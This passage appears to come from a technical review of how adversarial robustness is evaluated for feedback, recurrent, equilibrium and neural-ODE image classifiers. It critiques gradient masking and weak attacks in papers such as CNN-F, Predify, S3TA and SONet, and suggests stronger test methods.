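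This construction does not apply directly to most recurrent classifiers because their loops do not return an image. A tester could still adapt the idea to a model that settles, by searching for an input and a resting state together and penalizing any mismatch between them. As with Defense-GAN, an example found this way counts as a successful attack only if the deployed model also misclassifies it.

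### Does adversarial training mask gradients too?

Athalye and colleagues believed that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not cause obfuscated gradients. Gradient attacks by Athalye and colleagues succeeded on some inputs but did not disprove the claims of Mądry and colleagues, whose evaluation had already included the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) repeats this view without qualification.

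Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, disagreed. They trained a small network with a PGD adversary on two classes of points lying on parallel lines at heights 0 and 2. The best boundary is halfway between them, at height 1. The trained network's gradients were nearly zero everywhere except near that boundary. FGSM and its iterated version reached the boundary, while PGD used part of its allowed perturbation moving sideways and stopped short. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that adversarial training had shattered the gradients and that the network had overfitted to PGD.

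The toy experiment shows that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks. The paper attributes the result to PGD taking account of the gradient's magnitude, unlike the other two attacks, but the common sign-based form of PGD ignores magnitude. The paper's test on handwritten digits also suggests otherwise. A gradient-free attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' trained model to 90.6%, while the best white-box attack at the time had reduced it to 88.79%. If the model's gradients had been badly masked, one would expect the gradient-free attack to reduce accuracy more than the white-box attack.

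Later evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, varying only the random seed. One network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. Another did better under PGD, at 28.7%, but had only 10.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the difference came from Square, the only gradient-free attack in the set, which is a clear sign of masking.

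With those settings, seven of ten training runs masked their gradients. None did when the batch size, the number of images per training update, was doubled, and all ten did when the weight on the robustness term was lowered. Adversarial training is not designed to obfuscate gradients, but a network trained with it can learn to mask them. Good results for the method therefore don't show that the next model trained with it will be free of masking. Li and colleagues also saw some runs start to mask and later recover, so the result can depend on which saved copy of the network someone tests.

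## Attacking image networks with feedback

A feedback network that makes several passes over one image usually produces a prediction after each pass. The model returns only the last prediction, or an average, but an attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient of any prediction. The returned output often has the least useful gradient, because that gradient passes through the most layers and gates. An image that fools an early pass may also fool the finished model, and the attacker can check this with little computation.

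### One attack for each pass

Let $z_t(x)$ be the class scores after iteration $t$, where iteration 0 is the initial feedforward pass and $T$ is the last iteration. Let $\hat z(x)$ be the scores that the deployed model actually returns. PGD can then climb any of these losses:

$$L_t = \ell(z_t(x'), y), \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \ell(\hat z(x'), y), \qquad L_{\Sigma} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} w_t\, \ell(z_t(x'), y)$$

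$L_0$ gives the first-pass attack and $L_{\text{out}}$ the end-to-end attack. Intermediate values of $t$ give intermediate-pass attacks. An early output has a cleaner gradient but belongs to a different classifier from the one being attacked. As $t$ increases, the output gets closer to the real target but becomes harder to differentiate.

The sum $L_\Sigma$ is useful when gradients from different iterations point in different directions. In the tanh loop whose final gradient pointed the wrong way, the derivatives of the first five outputs add up to about 8.7, which has the right sign. But the gradients can also differ in size by orders of magnitude, and the largest then determines the direction for nearly every pixel. Dividing each gradient by its length before adding them prevents this. Neither version is always better, so both are worth running.

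The tester should run the deployed model after every attack step, because an attack on an early output can reach an image that the deployed model misclassifies and then move past it in later steps. An attack on an image counts as successful if any of the methods succeeds. The tester can also run end-to-end PGD starting from the images that the first-pass attack found. If the model correctly classifies the resulting images where the first-pass attack had already succeeded, the end-to-end gradient is probably faulty.

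Attacking every output separately is practical for short loops. An attack on $z_t$ needs only the first $t+1$ passes, so with sixteen outputs the separate attacks take 136 passes per attack step, compared with 16 for the end-to-end attack alone. With less compute, a tester could attack only the first output, the returned one, one or two in between, and the sum.

An early output is worth attacking only if its accuracy is above chance. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) reran an earlier predictive-coding network and found that its accuracy stayed at chance until the last few iterations. A first-pass attack on that network would follow the gradient of a chance-level prediction. Measuring clean accuracy at every iteration takes minutes and shows which outputs are worth attacking.

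### The gates in CNN-F

CNN-F has a usable prediction at every pass, but it also has hard gates. Its initial pass is an ordinary convolutional network. In later passes, the sign of $g$, the features implied by the previous prediction, controls how the network treats its own features $f$:

$$\text{AdaReLU}(f) = \begin{cases} \max(f, 0) & \text{if } g \ge 0 \\ \max(-f, 0) & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

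The pooling layers work in the same way and take the largest value in a region where $g$ is positive or zero and the smallest where $g$ is negative. The forward pass therefore favours features whose sign agrees with the current prediction.

The gate is equivalent to $\max(-f, 0) + f \cdot H(g)$, where $H(g)$ is 1 when $g \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. If $f = 2$ and $g$ moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the output drops from 2 to 0, but the derivative with respect to $g$ is zero on both sides of the jump. An attacker using automatic differentiation therefore gets gradients that treat the gate's setting as fixed, even though a small change to the image can flip it.

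BPDA needs a smooth replacement for $H(g)$, such as the sigmoid $\sigma(g/s)$ with width $s$. The derivative with respect to $g$ becomes $f\,\sigma'(g/s)/s$. In the example, a width of 0.1 gives a derivative of about 5, with the correct sign. A very narrow curve passes gradients only through the few gates about to flip, while a very wide one also passes them through gates that no permitted perturbation could flip. The tester can't know the best width in advance and should try several.

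Huang and colleagues also approximated the gates' gradients, though they do not describe how. They found that, on networks with ordinary training, the end-to-end attack was weaker than the first-pass attack. They attributed this to the approximated gradients and the greater depth of the unrolled network.

Depth seems the weaker explanation, at least for Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, which trained with only two feedback iterations. Du and colleagues got a useful gradient through 1,500 small steps of a different loop, and CNN-F's updates are fairly small too. With the update rate of 0.1 used on CIFAR-10, each iteration keeps 90% of the previous input features, so the original features still have a weight of 81% after two iterations. The later passes therefore start from almost the same place as the initial one, which probably also explains why images that fool the initial pass often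 fool the last. But no experiment in the paper separates the effect of the gates from that of depth. One could do so by varying the stand-in and the number of iterations one at a time.

### Reading the CIFAR-10 results

Huang and colleagues combined CNN-F with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They generated the training examples with seven-step PGD on the initial pass only, and averaged their results over three training runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a limit of 8/255. "Block 5" and "block 3" are the points in the network to which the feedback returns. Block 3 is earlier, so returning feedback there puts more layers inside the loop.

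| Model and returned output | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, end to end | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end to end | Transfer from the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.1 | 42.3 | same attack | 66.6 | same attack | not run |
| CNN-F, block 5, last | 78.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 66.2 |
| CNN-F, block 5, average | 80.3 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 71.6 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| CNN-F, block 3, last | 78.9 | 46.0 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
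| CNN-F, block 3, average | 79.9 | 45.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 64.9 |

In the main comparison, which uses the strongest single attack on each network, CNN-F read at its last iteration scores 48.9%, 6.6 points above the plain network's 42.3%.

The bottom row, from the paper's appendix, is the most informative for a tester. The first-pass attack left 45.6% accuracy and the end-to-end attack 67.4%, on the same models with the same perturbation limit. So for at least 21.8% of the test images, the first-pass attack found an adversarial example that the end-to-end attack missed, and the 67.4% figure overstates the models' robustness. Even the transfer attack did better than the end-to-end attack, leaving 64.9% accuracy, although its images were made on a plain network without using CNN-F's weights.

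Moving the feedback from block 5 to block 3 raised the last output's accuracy under the end-to-end attack from 49.4% to 60.5%, but accuracy under the first-pass attack fell from 48.9% to 46.0%. If the longer loop had made the model more robust, we would expect accuracy to rise under both attacks. A better explanation is that the end-to-end attack's gradient deteriorates as more gates enter the loop.

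The model with the headline result shows no such gap, but its SPSA result is odd. SPSA estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone, and on the plain network it was a weak attack, leaving accuracy 24 points higher than PGD did. On CNN-F's final output, it came within about 2 points of PGD. Feedback may make the loss easier for SPSA to climb, or PGD may have underperformed because its gradient missed the gates, whereas SPSA compares real outputs, which can change when a gate flips. If a good end-to-end gradient beat SPSA by 24 points here too, accuracy would be about 27%, well below the plain network's. This figure is an extrapolation, but it shows how much could depend on the quality of the gradient.

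The choice of training attack strengthens this suspicion. Attacks on the models' final output did slightly less damage than first-pass attacks, though one would expect them to do more because the models had been trained only against first-pass attacks.

Huang and colleagues also report the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which can be higher than the share of images that survive all of them. Their headline CNN-F model classified 78.7% of images correctly before any attack, 48.9% under the first-pass attack and 49.4% under the end-to-end attack. The share that survived both could be anywhere from 19.6% to 48.9%, depending on how much the two sets of survivors overlap, and the published averages are not enough to narrow that range. If some other attack broke an additional 6.6% of images, CNN-F would fall to the plain network's 42.3%, although the plain network might also lose a few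 more images to additional attacks.

The paper omits several obvious attacks. It does not attack the one intermediate output that two feedback iterations produce, or a sum of losses. It also reports no results for different gate stand-ins, AutoAttack, or transfer from another CNN-F. The transfer images came only from a plain network, which is probably a worse substitute for CNN-F than a second copy trained from another random seed.

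Huang and colleagues suggest that a user might prefer a variant with higher end-to-end accuracy if attackers cannot reach the intermediate outputs. This is a poor basis for choosing a model, for the reasons already given about secret states. Here it would favour the block 3 variant, which is less robust to the strongest attack they ran.

In an earlier experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they also found that later iterations corrected the wrong predictions of the initial pass. The attack targeted the initial pass. Later passes are different classifiers, so some recovery is expected from any attack that doesn't target them. Showing that feedback corrects adversarial images in general would require attacking each later output directly.

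### Predify and success relative to the first pass

Choksi and colleagues added feedback to networks that other people had already trained. Their software, Predify, leaves the original weights alone and trains only new backward connections, which learn to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. At each iteration, layer $n$ then updates its activity $e_n$ as follows:

$$e_n(t+1) = \beta W e_{n-1}(t+1) + \lambda d_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\, e_n(t) - \alpha \nabla E_{n-1}(t)$$

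Here $W$ is the original feedforward layer, $d_n$ is the reconstruction from above, and $E_{n-1}$ is the error in reconstructing the layer below. The adversarial tests used $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so most of each update still comes from the feedforward path. At timestep 0, the initial pass, the network is identical to the original. The method did not involve adversarial training.

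The experiments used two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly at every timestep. Every attack was targeted, and each image kept the same target class throughout. The attacks were iterated FGSM, PGD with a random start, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted label. HopSkipJump was tested only on EfficientNetB0, with 100 images. On average, attacks succeeded less often at later timesteps than at timestep 0, but at some perturbation sizes they succeeded more often.

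The selection of images is a sensible control. Feedback lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by about two points by timestep 15, and without the selection, it would have been hard to separate that drop from any change in robustness. Keeping the target fixed also makes the timesteps comparable.

The design can't distinguish a more robust model from a weaker attack. Choksi and colleagues do not specify which gradient their attacks followed. If they backpropagated from the timestep being tested, the gradient passed through more iterations at later timesteps, so the attack may have weakened as $t$ increased. If they used the gradient from timestep 0, later success rates measure how well the images transfer to a slightly different classifier, and these rates could fall with no change in robustness.

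The update rule itself contains a gradient, $\nabla E_{n-1}$, so differentiating through the rule requires second derivatives. Code that treats this inner gradient as a constant silently drops part of the attack gradient. The dropped part may be significant even though its coefficient is only 0.01, because Predify can rescale the inner gradient separately at each layer.

HopSkipJump avoids these problems because it needs no gradient. It is the most relevant of the three attacks, but it has the least data. A change of five percentage points on 100 images is only five images, and the success of a label-only attack depends heavily on how many queries it is allowed.

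Plotting attack success relative to timestep 0 also hides the absolute success rate, so a fall from 95% to 90% looks the same as a fall from 15% to 10%. The raw curves in the appendix show that fooling the network at a later timestep takes only a slightly larger perturbation. None of these figures is a robust accuracy, because a targeted attack counts as a failure if the network misclassifies the image as anything other than the target class. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses".

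A fairer test of the same idea would run the full set of attacks at each timestep, including on the images that already fooled the network at timestep 0, and count what survives. *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, by Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues from the same research group, found that their networks relied more on top-down predictions as the noise increased. That helps explain what the feedback does, but it is not an independent attack on Predify.

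### Sequential attention and the number of passes

A smooth loop removes the problem of gates, so it allows a cleaner test of whether more iterations increase robustness. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski et al., 2019) presents S3TA, a fully differentiable model with such a loop. S3TA runs a large convolutional network over the image once and stores the resulting features. A recurrent controller then queries these features several times, each time selecting where to attend based on what it has found so far, and the last iteration produces the label.

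They trained it adversarially on ImageNet and attacked it end to end with targeted PGD at a limit of 16/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained with ten-step PGD. The number after S3TA is the number of iterations.

| Model | 10 attack steps | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, without attention | 53.5 | 36.9 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| S3TA-2 | 55.1 | 40.1 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
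| S3TA-4 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| S3TA-8 | 56.0 | 42.6 | 40.2 | 38.5 |
| S3TA-16 | 57.5 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 38.7 |

The table supports using long attacks. A tester who stopped after ten steps would have overestimated S3TA-16's accuracy by almost 19 points. Zoran and colleagues found that results for most models changed little beyond 1,000 steps.

They describe the results as a "computational race" in which more iterations defend against stronger attacks, but the evidence for this is weak beyond four iterations. Under the longest attack, going from two iterations to four gained 4 points, while going from four to sixteen gained only 0.7. The attacker also reached the chosen target slightly more often on S3TA-16 (48.2%) than on S3TA-4 (47.5%). The attention mechanism does seem to help, as even S3TA-2 beat the plain network by 4.5 points.

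Trained with 30-step PGD, S3TA-16 kept 46.1% accuracy under 1,000 attack steps, against 43.4% for the best earlier defence. But these attacks were targeted, with the target chosen at random from 1,000 classes. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, 200-step PGD cut accuracy to 9.8%, compared with 6.3% for the plain network. Only this untargeted test matches the definition of robust accuracy, so 46.1% greatly overstates the share of images that no small change can break.

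Zoran and colleagues checked for gradient masking. The loss surface around their images was smooth, and SPSA on 1,000 images did less damage than PGD. The SPSA result is weak evidence against masking, because SPSA reached its target on only about 2% of images for every model they tried, including the plain one.

A better reason to trust their gradient is that every iteration reads the same stored image features, so even the last one has a short path back to the image. Still, they concede in a footnote that PGD is "not necessarily the most suited attack for sequential models", and they did not attack earlier outputs. Those would have been easy to get, because they had already used them to make the sixteen-iteration model trainable, reading its prediction from the fourth iteration for the first 35 rounds of training and from the eighth for the next 35. Another untried option is to skip the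 controller and push the stored features towards those of an image from another class, then check whether the full model changes its prediction.

### A feedback loop that corrects the image

Rafid and Sandu (2023), in *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, borrowed their loop from control engineering. A classifier $f$ makes a prediction, a small controller network $g$ turns the prediction into a correction, and the classifier runs again on the corrected image:

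$$\tilde x = x - g(f(x)), \qquad \hat y = f(\tilde x)$$

They trained both networks together on clean images and ten-step PGD examples. Unlike in CNN-F's training, the attack ran through the whole unrolled model. Further loops did not noticeably improve the model's robustness.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the larger of their two classifiers kept 73.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 49.0% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the same design kept 45.5% and standard adversarial training kept 45.7%. The paper does not convincingly explain why the design gained 24 points on one dataset and none on a closely related one.

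The source of such a gain is also unclear. In an engineering system, a sensor compares the output with a reference value, such as the desired water level in a tank. The controller here has no reference, because the right label is what the model has to predict. On CIFAR-10 it receives ten class scores and must produce a correction for 3,072 pixel values. Many different perturbations lead to the same ten scores, and the controller must respond to all of them identically. On CIFAR-100 it receives a hundred scores, which carry more information, but the gain disappears. A second version that also gave the controller features from inside the classifier did about as well as the first. The CIFAR-10 result could still be right, since joint training changes the classifier too, but a failed attack is a serious possibility.

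Rafid and Sandu evaluated the model with FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They do not mention choosing a separate gradient for testing, so all four attacks presumably used the gradient of the final output through the feedback loop. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, which suggests that PGD had converged. However, if the shared gradient is misleading, all four attacks could converge and still overestimate the model's robustness.

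The chain rule suggests what to try next. With $J_f$ and $J_g$ for the derivatives of the two networks, the end-to-end gradient depends on

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x} = J_f(\tilde x)\,\bigl(I - J_g(f(x))\, J_f(x)\bigr)$$

If the controller has learned to cancel changes in the directions where the classifier is most sensitive, the bracket shrinks the gradient in those directions. One attack would drop the second term, recomputing the correction at every attack step but passing no gradient through the controller. Another would ignore the loop and try to fool only the first-pass output $f(x)$. Both take little compute, but the paper includes neither. It also has no transferred or gradient-free attacks, so I would not put much weight on the 73%.

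### Noise tests and single-step attacks

Some feedback networks are claimed to be robust without being tested against adversarial attacks. Calhas and Oliveira tested their Deep Feedback Models on random noise, image corruptions and small training sets, so there is no attacker's gradient to assess. The improvement under noise was also modest. On shrunken ImageNet images, feedback raised accuracy from 36.3% to 41.8% without noise, and from 26.0% to 27.8% at the highest noise level. The feedback model was more accurate throughout, but it lost more accuracy to noise than the feedforward model did.

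An adversarial test of these models would have to average gradients over the random initial state and attack all five iterations. The first-pass attack looks promising because the decaying weights give the first iteration about 64% of the total. Calhas and Oliveira also built a control version that iterates just as often but receives no feedback. Attacking both versions would help separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition.

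Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons more carefully than most in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. They built small recurrent networks with and without a connection from the top layer to the bottom one, and gave both kinds nearly the same number of parameters, about 1.6 million. They trained ten copies of each, with and without dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Networks with both feedback and dropout kept the highest accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

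However, they used only FGSM, with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.05 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Their account of the results does not specify which output's loss supplied the gradient. The networks make a prediction at each of ten iterations and were trained on the sum of all ten losses, so that sum would be a natural choice, but the final output's loss is equally possible.

At the largest limit, equivalent to almost 13/255, accuracy was still roughly 34% to 40%, although none of the networks had adversarial training. CNN-F's plain counterpart, which was adversarially trained, kept 42.3% under PGD at 8/255. The comparison is loose because the datasets and networks differ, but it suggests that a single gradient step missed many adversarial examples. A stronger attack would probably lower all the curves and might change their order. Feedback lengthens some of the paths the gradient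 must travel, so the networks with feedback could have looked better partly because FGSM had a worse gradient to follow. The ten copies of each network make the measured differences more reliable but can't correct for an attack that favours one design.

In these papers, Rafid and Sandu, Calhas and Oliveira, and Greco and colleagues ran no new attacks on CNN-F or Predify. Choksi and colleagues discuss CNN-F's results but tested only their own networks. Huang and colleagues released their code, and Choksi and colleagues released code and trained weights, so an independent tester could run the missing first-pass, intermediate-pass and summed-loss attacks without rebuilding either model.

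## Attacking equilibrium models and neural differential equations

An attacker can always unroll a feedback network that makes a fixed number of passes. Deep equilibrium models and neural differential equations complicate this because a numerical solver runs the loop, and standard software often computes the gradient without following the solver's steps. If the solver stops too early, or takes different steps when the input changes, the computed gradient may differ greatly from the true gradient of the model's output.

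### What the implicit gradient assumes

Suppose the solver has found a state $z^*$ with $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. If the input changes by a small $dx$, the solution moves by some $dz$, and the two sides of the equation must still agree:

$$dz = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,dz + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx \quad\Longrightarrow\quad dz = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,dx$$

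This is the implicit gradient. The matrix has one row for every number in the state, so inverting it directly costs too much. Software instead looks for a vector $u$ that satisfies

$$u = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} u + \nabla_z L, \qquad \nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} u$$

This is a second fixed-point problem, with its own solver and iteration limit. Either solver can stop too soon, but an early stop in the forward pass does more harm, because the formula is derived by assuming that the state the model returns is a solution. If it is not, the formula describes how a solution would move rather than how the returned state does.

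An equilibrium model with $f(z; x) = -1.5z + x$ has the solution $z^* = 0.4x$, so its implicit gradient is 0.4. Plain iteration from zero gives $x$, then $-0.5x$, then $1.75x$, and about $-9.85x$ after eight iterations. If the model returns the eighth state, its true derivative is about −9.85, so an attacker who uses the implicit gradient pushes the input in the wrong direction, and extra attack steps push it further that way.

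A tester can detect this failure by measuring how far the returned state is from satisfying the equation:

$$\frac{\|f(z_N; x) - z_N\|}{\|f(z_N; x)\|}$$

A small mismatch $|f(z; x) - z|$ is necessary for convergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the state is close to the solution. In the loop $f(z; x) = 0.99z + x$, for example, the distance from the solution is always 100 times the mismatch. The tester should also measure the mismatch on the attacked images, since a perturbation can stop the solver from converging on an image where it converged before.

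### Three other gradients

Yang and colleagues tested several replacements. The simplest starts from the state that the solver returned and runs a few more damped iterations:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_t + \lambda f(\hat z_t; x), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_N$$

The attacker treats $z_N$ as a constant and backpropagates only through the new iterations. Yang and colleagues used five iterations with $\lambda = 0.5$ when they trained models this way. The method needs no second solver, and damping makes the product of Jacobians less likely to grow.

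Unrolling can also start from an intermediate state $z_n$ that the solver passed through. The attack then computes its loss from an early state, much as an attack on an early pass of CNN-F does. Against a model that returned its third state, the strongest version of this attack unrolled the first state by a single undamped iteration. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation has to pass through later iterations before it does enough damage.

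The third method computes an adjoint, the vector $u$ above, alongside the forward pass. Their solver uses Broyden's method, which maintains a running estimate $B_n$ of the inverse Jacobian of $f(z; x) - z$. Each forward iteration is

$$z_{n+1} = z_n - \alpha B_n\left(f(z_n; x) - z_n\right)$$

and the adjoint reuses the same estimate:

$$v_n = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_n)\right)^{\!\top} u_n + \nabla_z L(z_n) - u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta B_n^{\top} v_n$$

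Multiplying $u_n$ by the transpose of $\partial f/\partial x$ gives an approximate gradient for each state along the path. The reuse keeps computation time moderate, at about 6.5 seconds per batch with ten-step PGD, compared with 5.4 seconds for unrolling from the final state. An attacker can follow one of these gradients or their average.

None of the three is the gradient of the computation that the model performs. In the example with a factor of −1.5, five damped iterations from the final state give 0.40, which has the same wrong sign as the implicit gradient. Backpropagating through the solver's own eight iterations would give −9.85. This is probably the most useful attack missing from the tests that Yang and colleagues report. Eight Broyden iterations make a short computation, and gradient checkpointing would keep memory use low.

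### A solver that had not converged

They trained equilibrium models adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 and ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models about the size of ResNet-18, a standard feedforward image network. The first column shows which gradient produced the training examples and how many forward iterations the solver was allowed.

| Training gradient and iterations | Clean | PGD, implicit gradient | PGD, unrolled from final state | Square |
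|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, 8 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Implicit, 18 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| Implicit, 50 | 73.5 | 37.3 | 36.7 | not reported |
| Unrolled, 8 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 45.3 |

The first model scored higher under attack than without one. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is a permitted input, so PGD must have changed some misclassified images into ones the model classified correctly. Running PGD for 1,000 steps gave 80.1%. The relative error was above 0.75 at every state, so the solver was far from a solution.

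Unrolling replaced the faulty gradient and more than halved the measured accuracy, to 37.1%. Square, a gradient-free attack, then reduced it to 6.0%, so a tester who stopped after unrolling would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 31 points.

Training probably made the masking worse. The model learned from adversarial examples generated with the faulty gradient, so it could do well by making that gradient useless. Yang and colleagues also kept the saved copy of each model that scored best on held-out images under PGD with the training gradient. For a model trained with the implicit gradient, this rule favours copies that mask that gradient. They raised the penalty on the size of the Jacobian to as much as eight times its usual weight, but the relative errors stayed above 0.6 and Square remained much stronger than PGD.

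Allowing 18 iterations solved this particular problem. The implicit and unrolled gradients then gave almost the same accuracy, and PGD did more damage than Square, as expected when the gradient works. Training slowed from 28 images per second to 22, and to only 5 with 50 iterations. Training with the unrolled gradient was faster, at 35 images per second, and brought the final relative error down to 0.04 with only eight iterations.

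### Early exits and the averaged state

Even when the solver converges, attacking the final state can make a model that returns an earlier state look far more robust than it is. With early exit, the model trained with 50 iterations (not the one that scored 80.0%) appeared to keep 75.3% accuracy under such an attack. An attack that used the adjoint at an intermediate state cut this to 12.4%.

Yang and colleagues chose the exit point by testing every state against off-the-shelf PGD and keeping the one that performed best. This selects the state where that attack is least effective, which may not be the hardest state to fool.

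They also tried returning the average of all the states. The next table shows the results for each choice of output on the model trained with the unrolled gradient. "Adjoint" and "unrolled" describe how they computed the gradient, and the words after them describe which states it came from.

| Returned state | Clean | Adjoint, final | Adjoint, intermediate | Adjoint, average | Unrolled, final | Unrolled, intermediate | Unrolled, average |
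|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 78.0 | 49.8 | 59.5 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 62.2 | 51.5 |
| Early | 79.6 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 79.7 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 47.1 |

Their rule for summarising such a table is to take the minimum over attacks for each defence, and then the maximum over defences:

$$R = \max_{d}\,\min_{a}\, R(d, a)$$

The minima are 42.7%, 29.4% and 47.1%, so the overall result is the largest of these, 47.1%. The minimum over attacks comes before the maximum over outputs because the defender commits to one output, and the attacker, who knows which one it is, then picks the best attack against it. Taking the largest number in the attack columns would give 62.2%, but that would require the attacker to choose the least effective of six methods.

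The rule's weakness is that every minimum is only an upper bound on true robustness, so the defence with the highest minimum may be the one that lacked a suitable attack. This is a real possibility for the averaged state. The model computes its prediction from the average of the states, but the strongest attack averaged the gradients of separate losses, one for each state. No attack in the table uses the gradient of the loss for the model's actual prediction.

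Yang and colleagues describe equilibrium models as competitive with feedforward networks, and sometimes slightly better. Their averaged model kept 47.1% accuracy under PGD and 48.4% under AutoAttack, while ResNet-18 kept 53.6% and 48.5%. Under their own rule of taking the lower accuracy, the equilibrium model scores 47.1% and ResNet-18 scores 48.5%. In the larger pair, the equilibrium model did better under AutoAttack, at 54.1% against 52.2%, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 51.7%. Both equilibrium models also had lower clean accuracy than the feedforward networks. The results are close and don't suggest that settling to an equilibrium adds robustness.

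AutoAttack is normally stronger than ten-step PGD, but here it often fails to beat PGD, which is another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to whichever approximate gradient they supply. They find it reassuring that their attacks defeat an equilibrium model that had no adversarial training, but ordinary PGD also reduces that model's accuracy to 0%, so defeating it doesn't show that an attack is strong.

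No attack on equilibrium image classifiers from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle these doubts. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) introduces equilibrium models that allow exact gradients, which could simplify such attacks by removing the choice between approximations.

### SONet and its stability theorem

Neural differential equations raise a similar problem through the solver's choice of time steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, a different group from the one behind CNN-F, both proposed a defence of this kind and found its main flaw. Their network, SONet, consists of blocks with two coupled states:

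$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top} z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(W x - \gamma z)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\gamma$ is a small damping factor. Without $\sigma$ and the damping, the combined state only rotates, so its length stays the same and a small difference between two inputs never grows.

Their theorem covers the full block with positive damping. For every $\delta > 0$, it guarantees a radius $\varepsilon(\delta) > 0$ such that two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other produce outputs within $\delta$ of each other, however long the equation runs. The theorem gives no value for $\varepsilon$, so it does not establish adversarial robustness at any particular perturbation size. A block that multiplied every difference by 1,000 would satisfy the same guarantee, with $\varepsilon = \delta/1000$. Protecting an image at a limit of 0.031 requires knowing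 how far the output must move before the label changes, which the theorem also does not provide, and then showing that the corresponding radius is at least 0.031.

The proof also uses the L2 distance, and converting to another distance can introduce a constant that depends on the input's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity limit allows an L2 distance about 55 times as large. The printed proof ends by bounding the length of one state, which in a nonlinear network does not by itself bound the distance between two states. The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to be positive, but the experiments set it to zero by default.

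The first results were nevertheless striking. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. SOBlock is an ordinary ten-layer residual network except that its first layer is a stabilized block. Neither SONet nor SOBlock had adversarial training, while the last network used TRADES.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
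| SONet | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| SOBlock | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

The 62.4% in the abstract is for SOBlock, where the theorem protects only the first layer. Under 20-step PGD, both new networks appeared more robust than adversarially trained ones and kept much higher clean accuracy. With 1,000 steps, only SOBlock still appeared more robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against SOBlock on every image. SPSA, which uses no gradient, left the TRADES network's accuracy 21 points higher than PGD did, but left SOBlock's 51 points lower.

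### How an adaptive solver spoils an attack

Huang, Yu and colleagues traced the failure of PGD to the solver. They mostly used Dormand–Prince, a method that evaluates $f$ six times to compute two estimates of the next state. If the estimates differ by more than a tolerance, the solver rejects the result and retries with a shorter time step. Otherwise, it accepts the result and uses the difference to choose the length of the next step. The step lengths therefore depend on the input, and each decision to accept or reject can cause a jump in the output.

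In a larger version of SOBlock, networks using either of two fixed-step methods fell to 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while networks using any of three adaptive solvers kept between 58% and 71%. An ordinary neural differential equation without the stabilizing design showed the same pattern, with 0% for fixed steps and 36% to 43% for the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver. An adaptive solver was therefore enough to produce apparent robustness.

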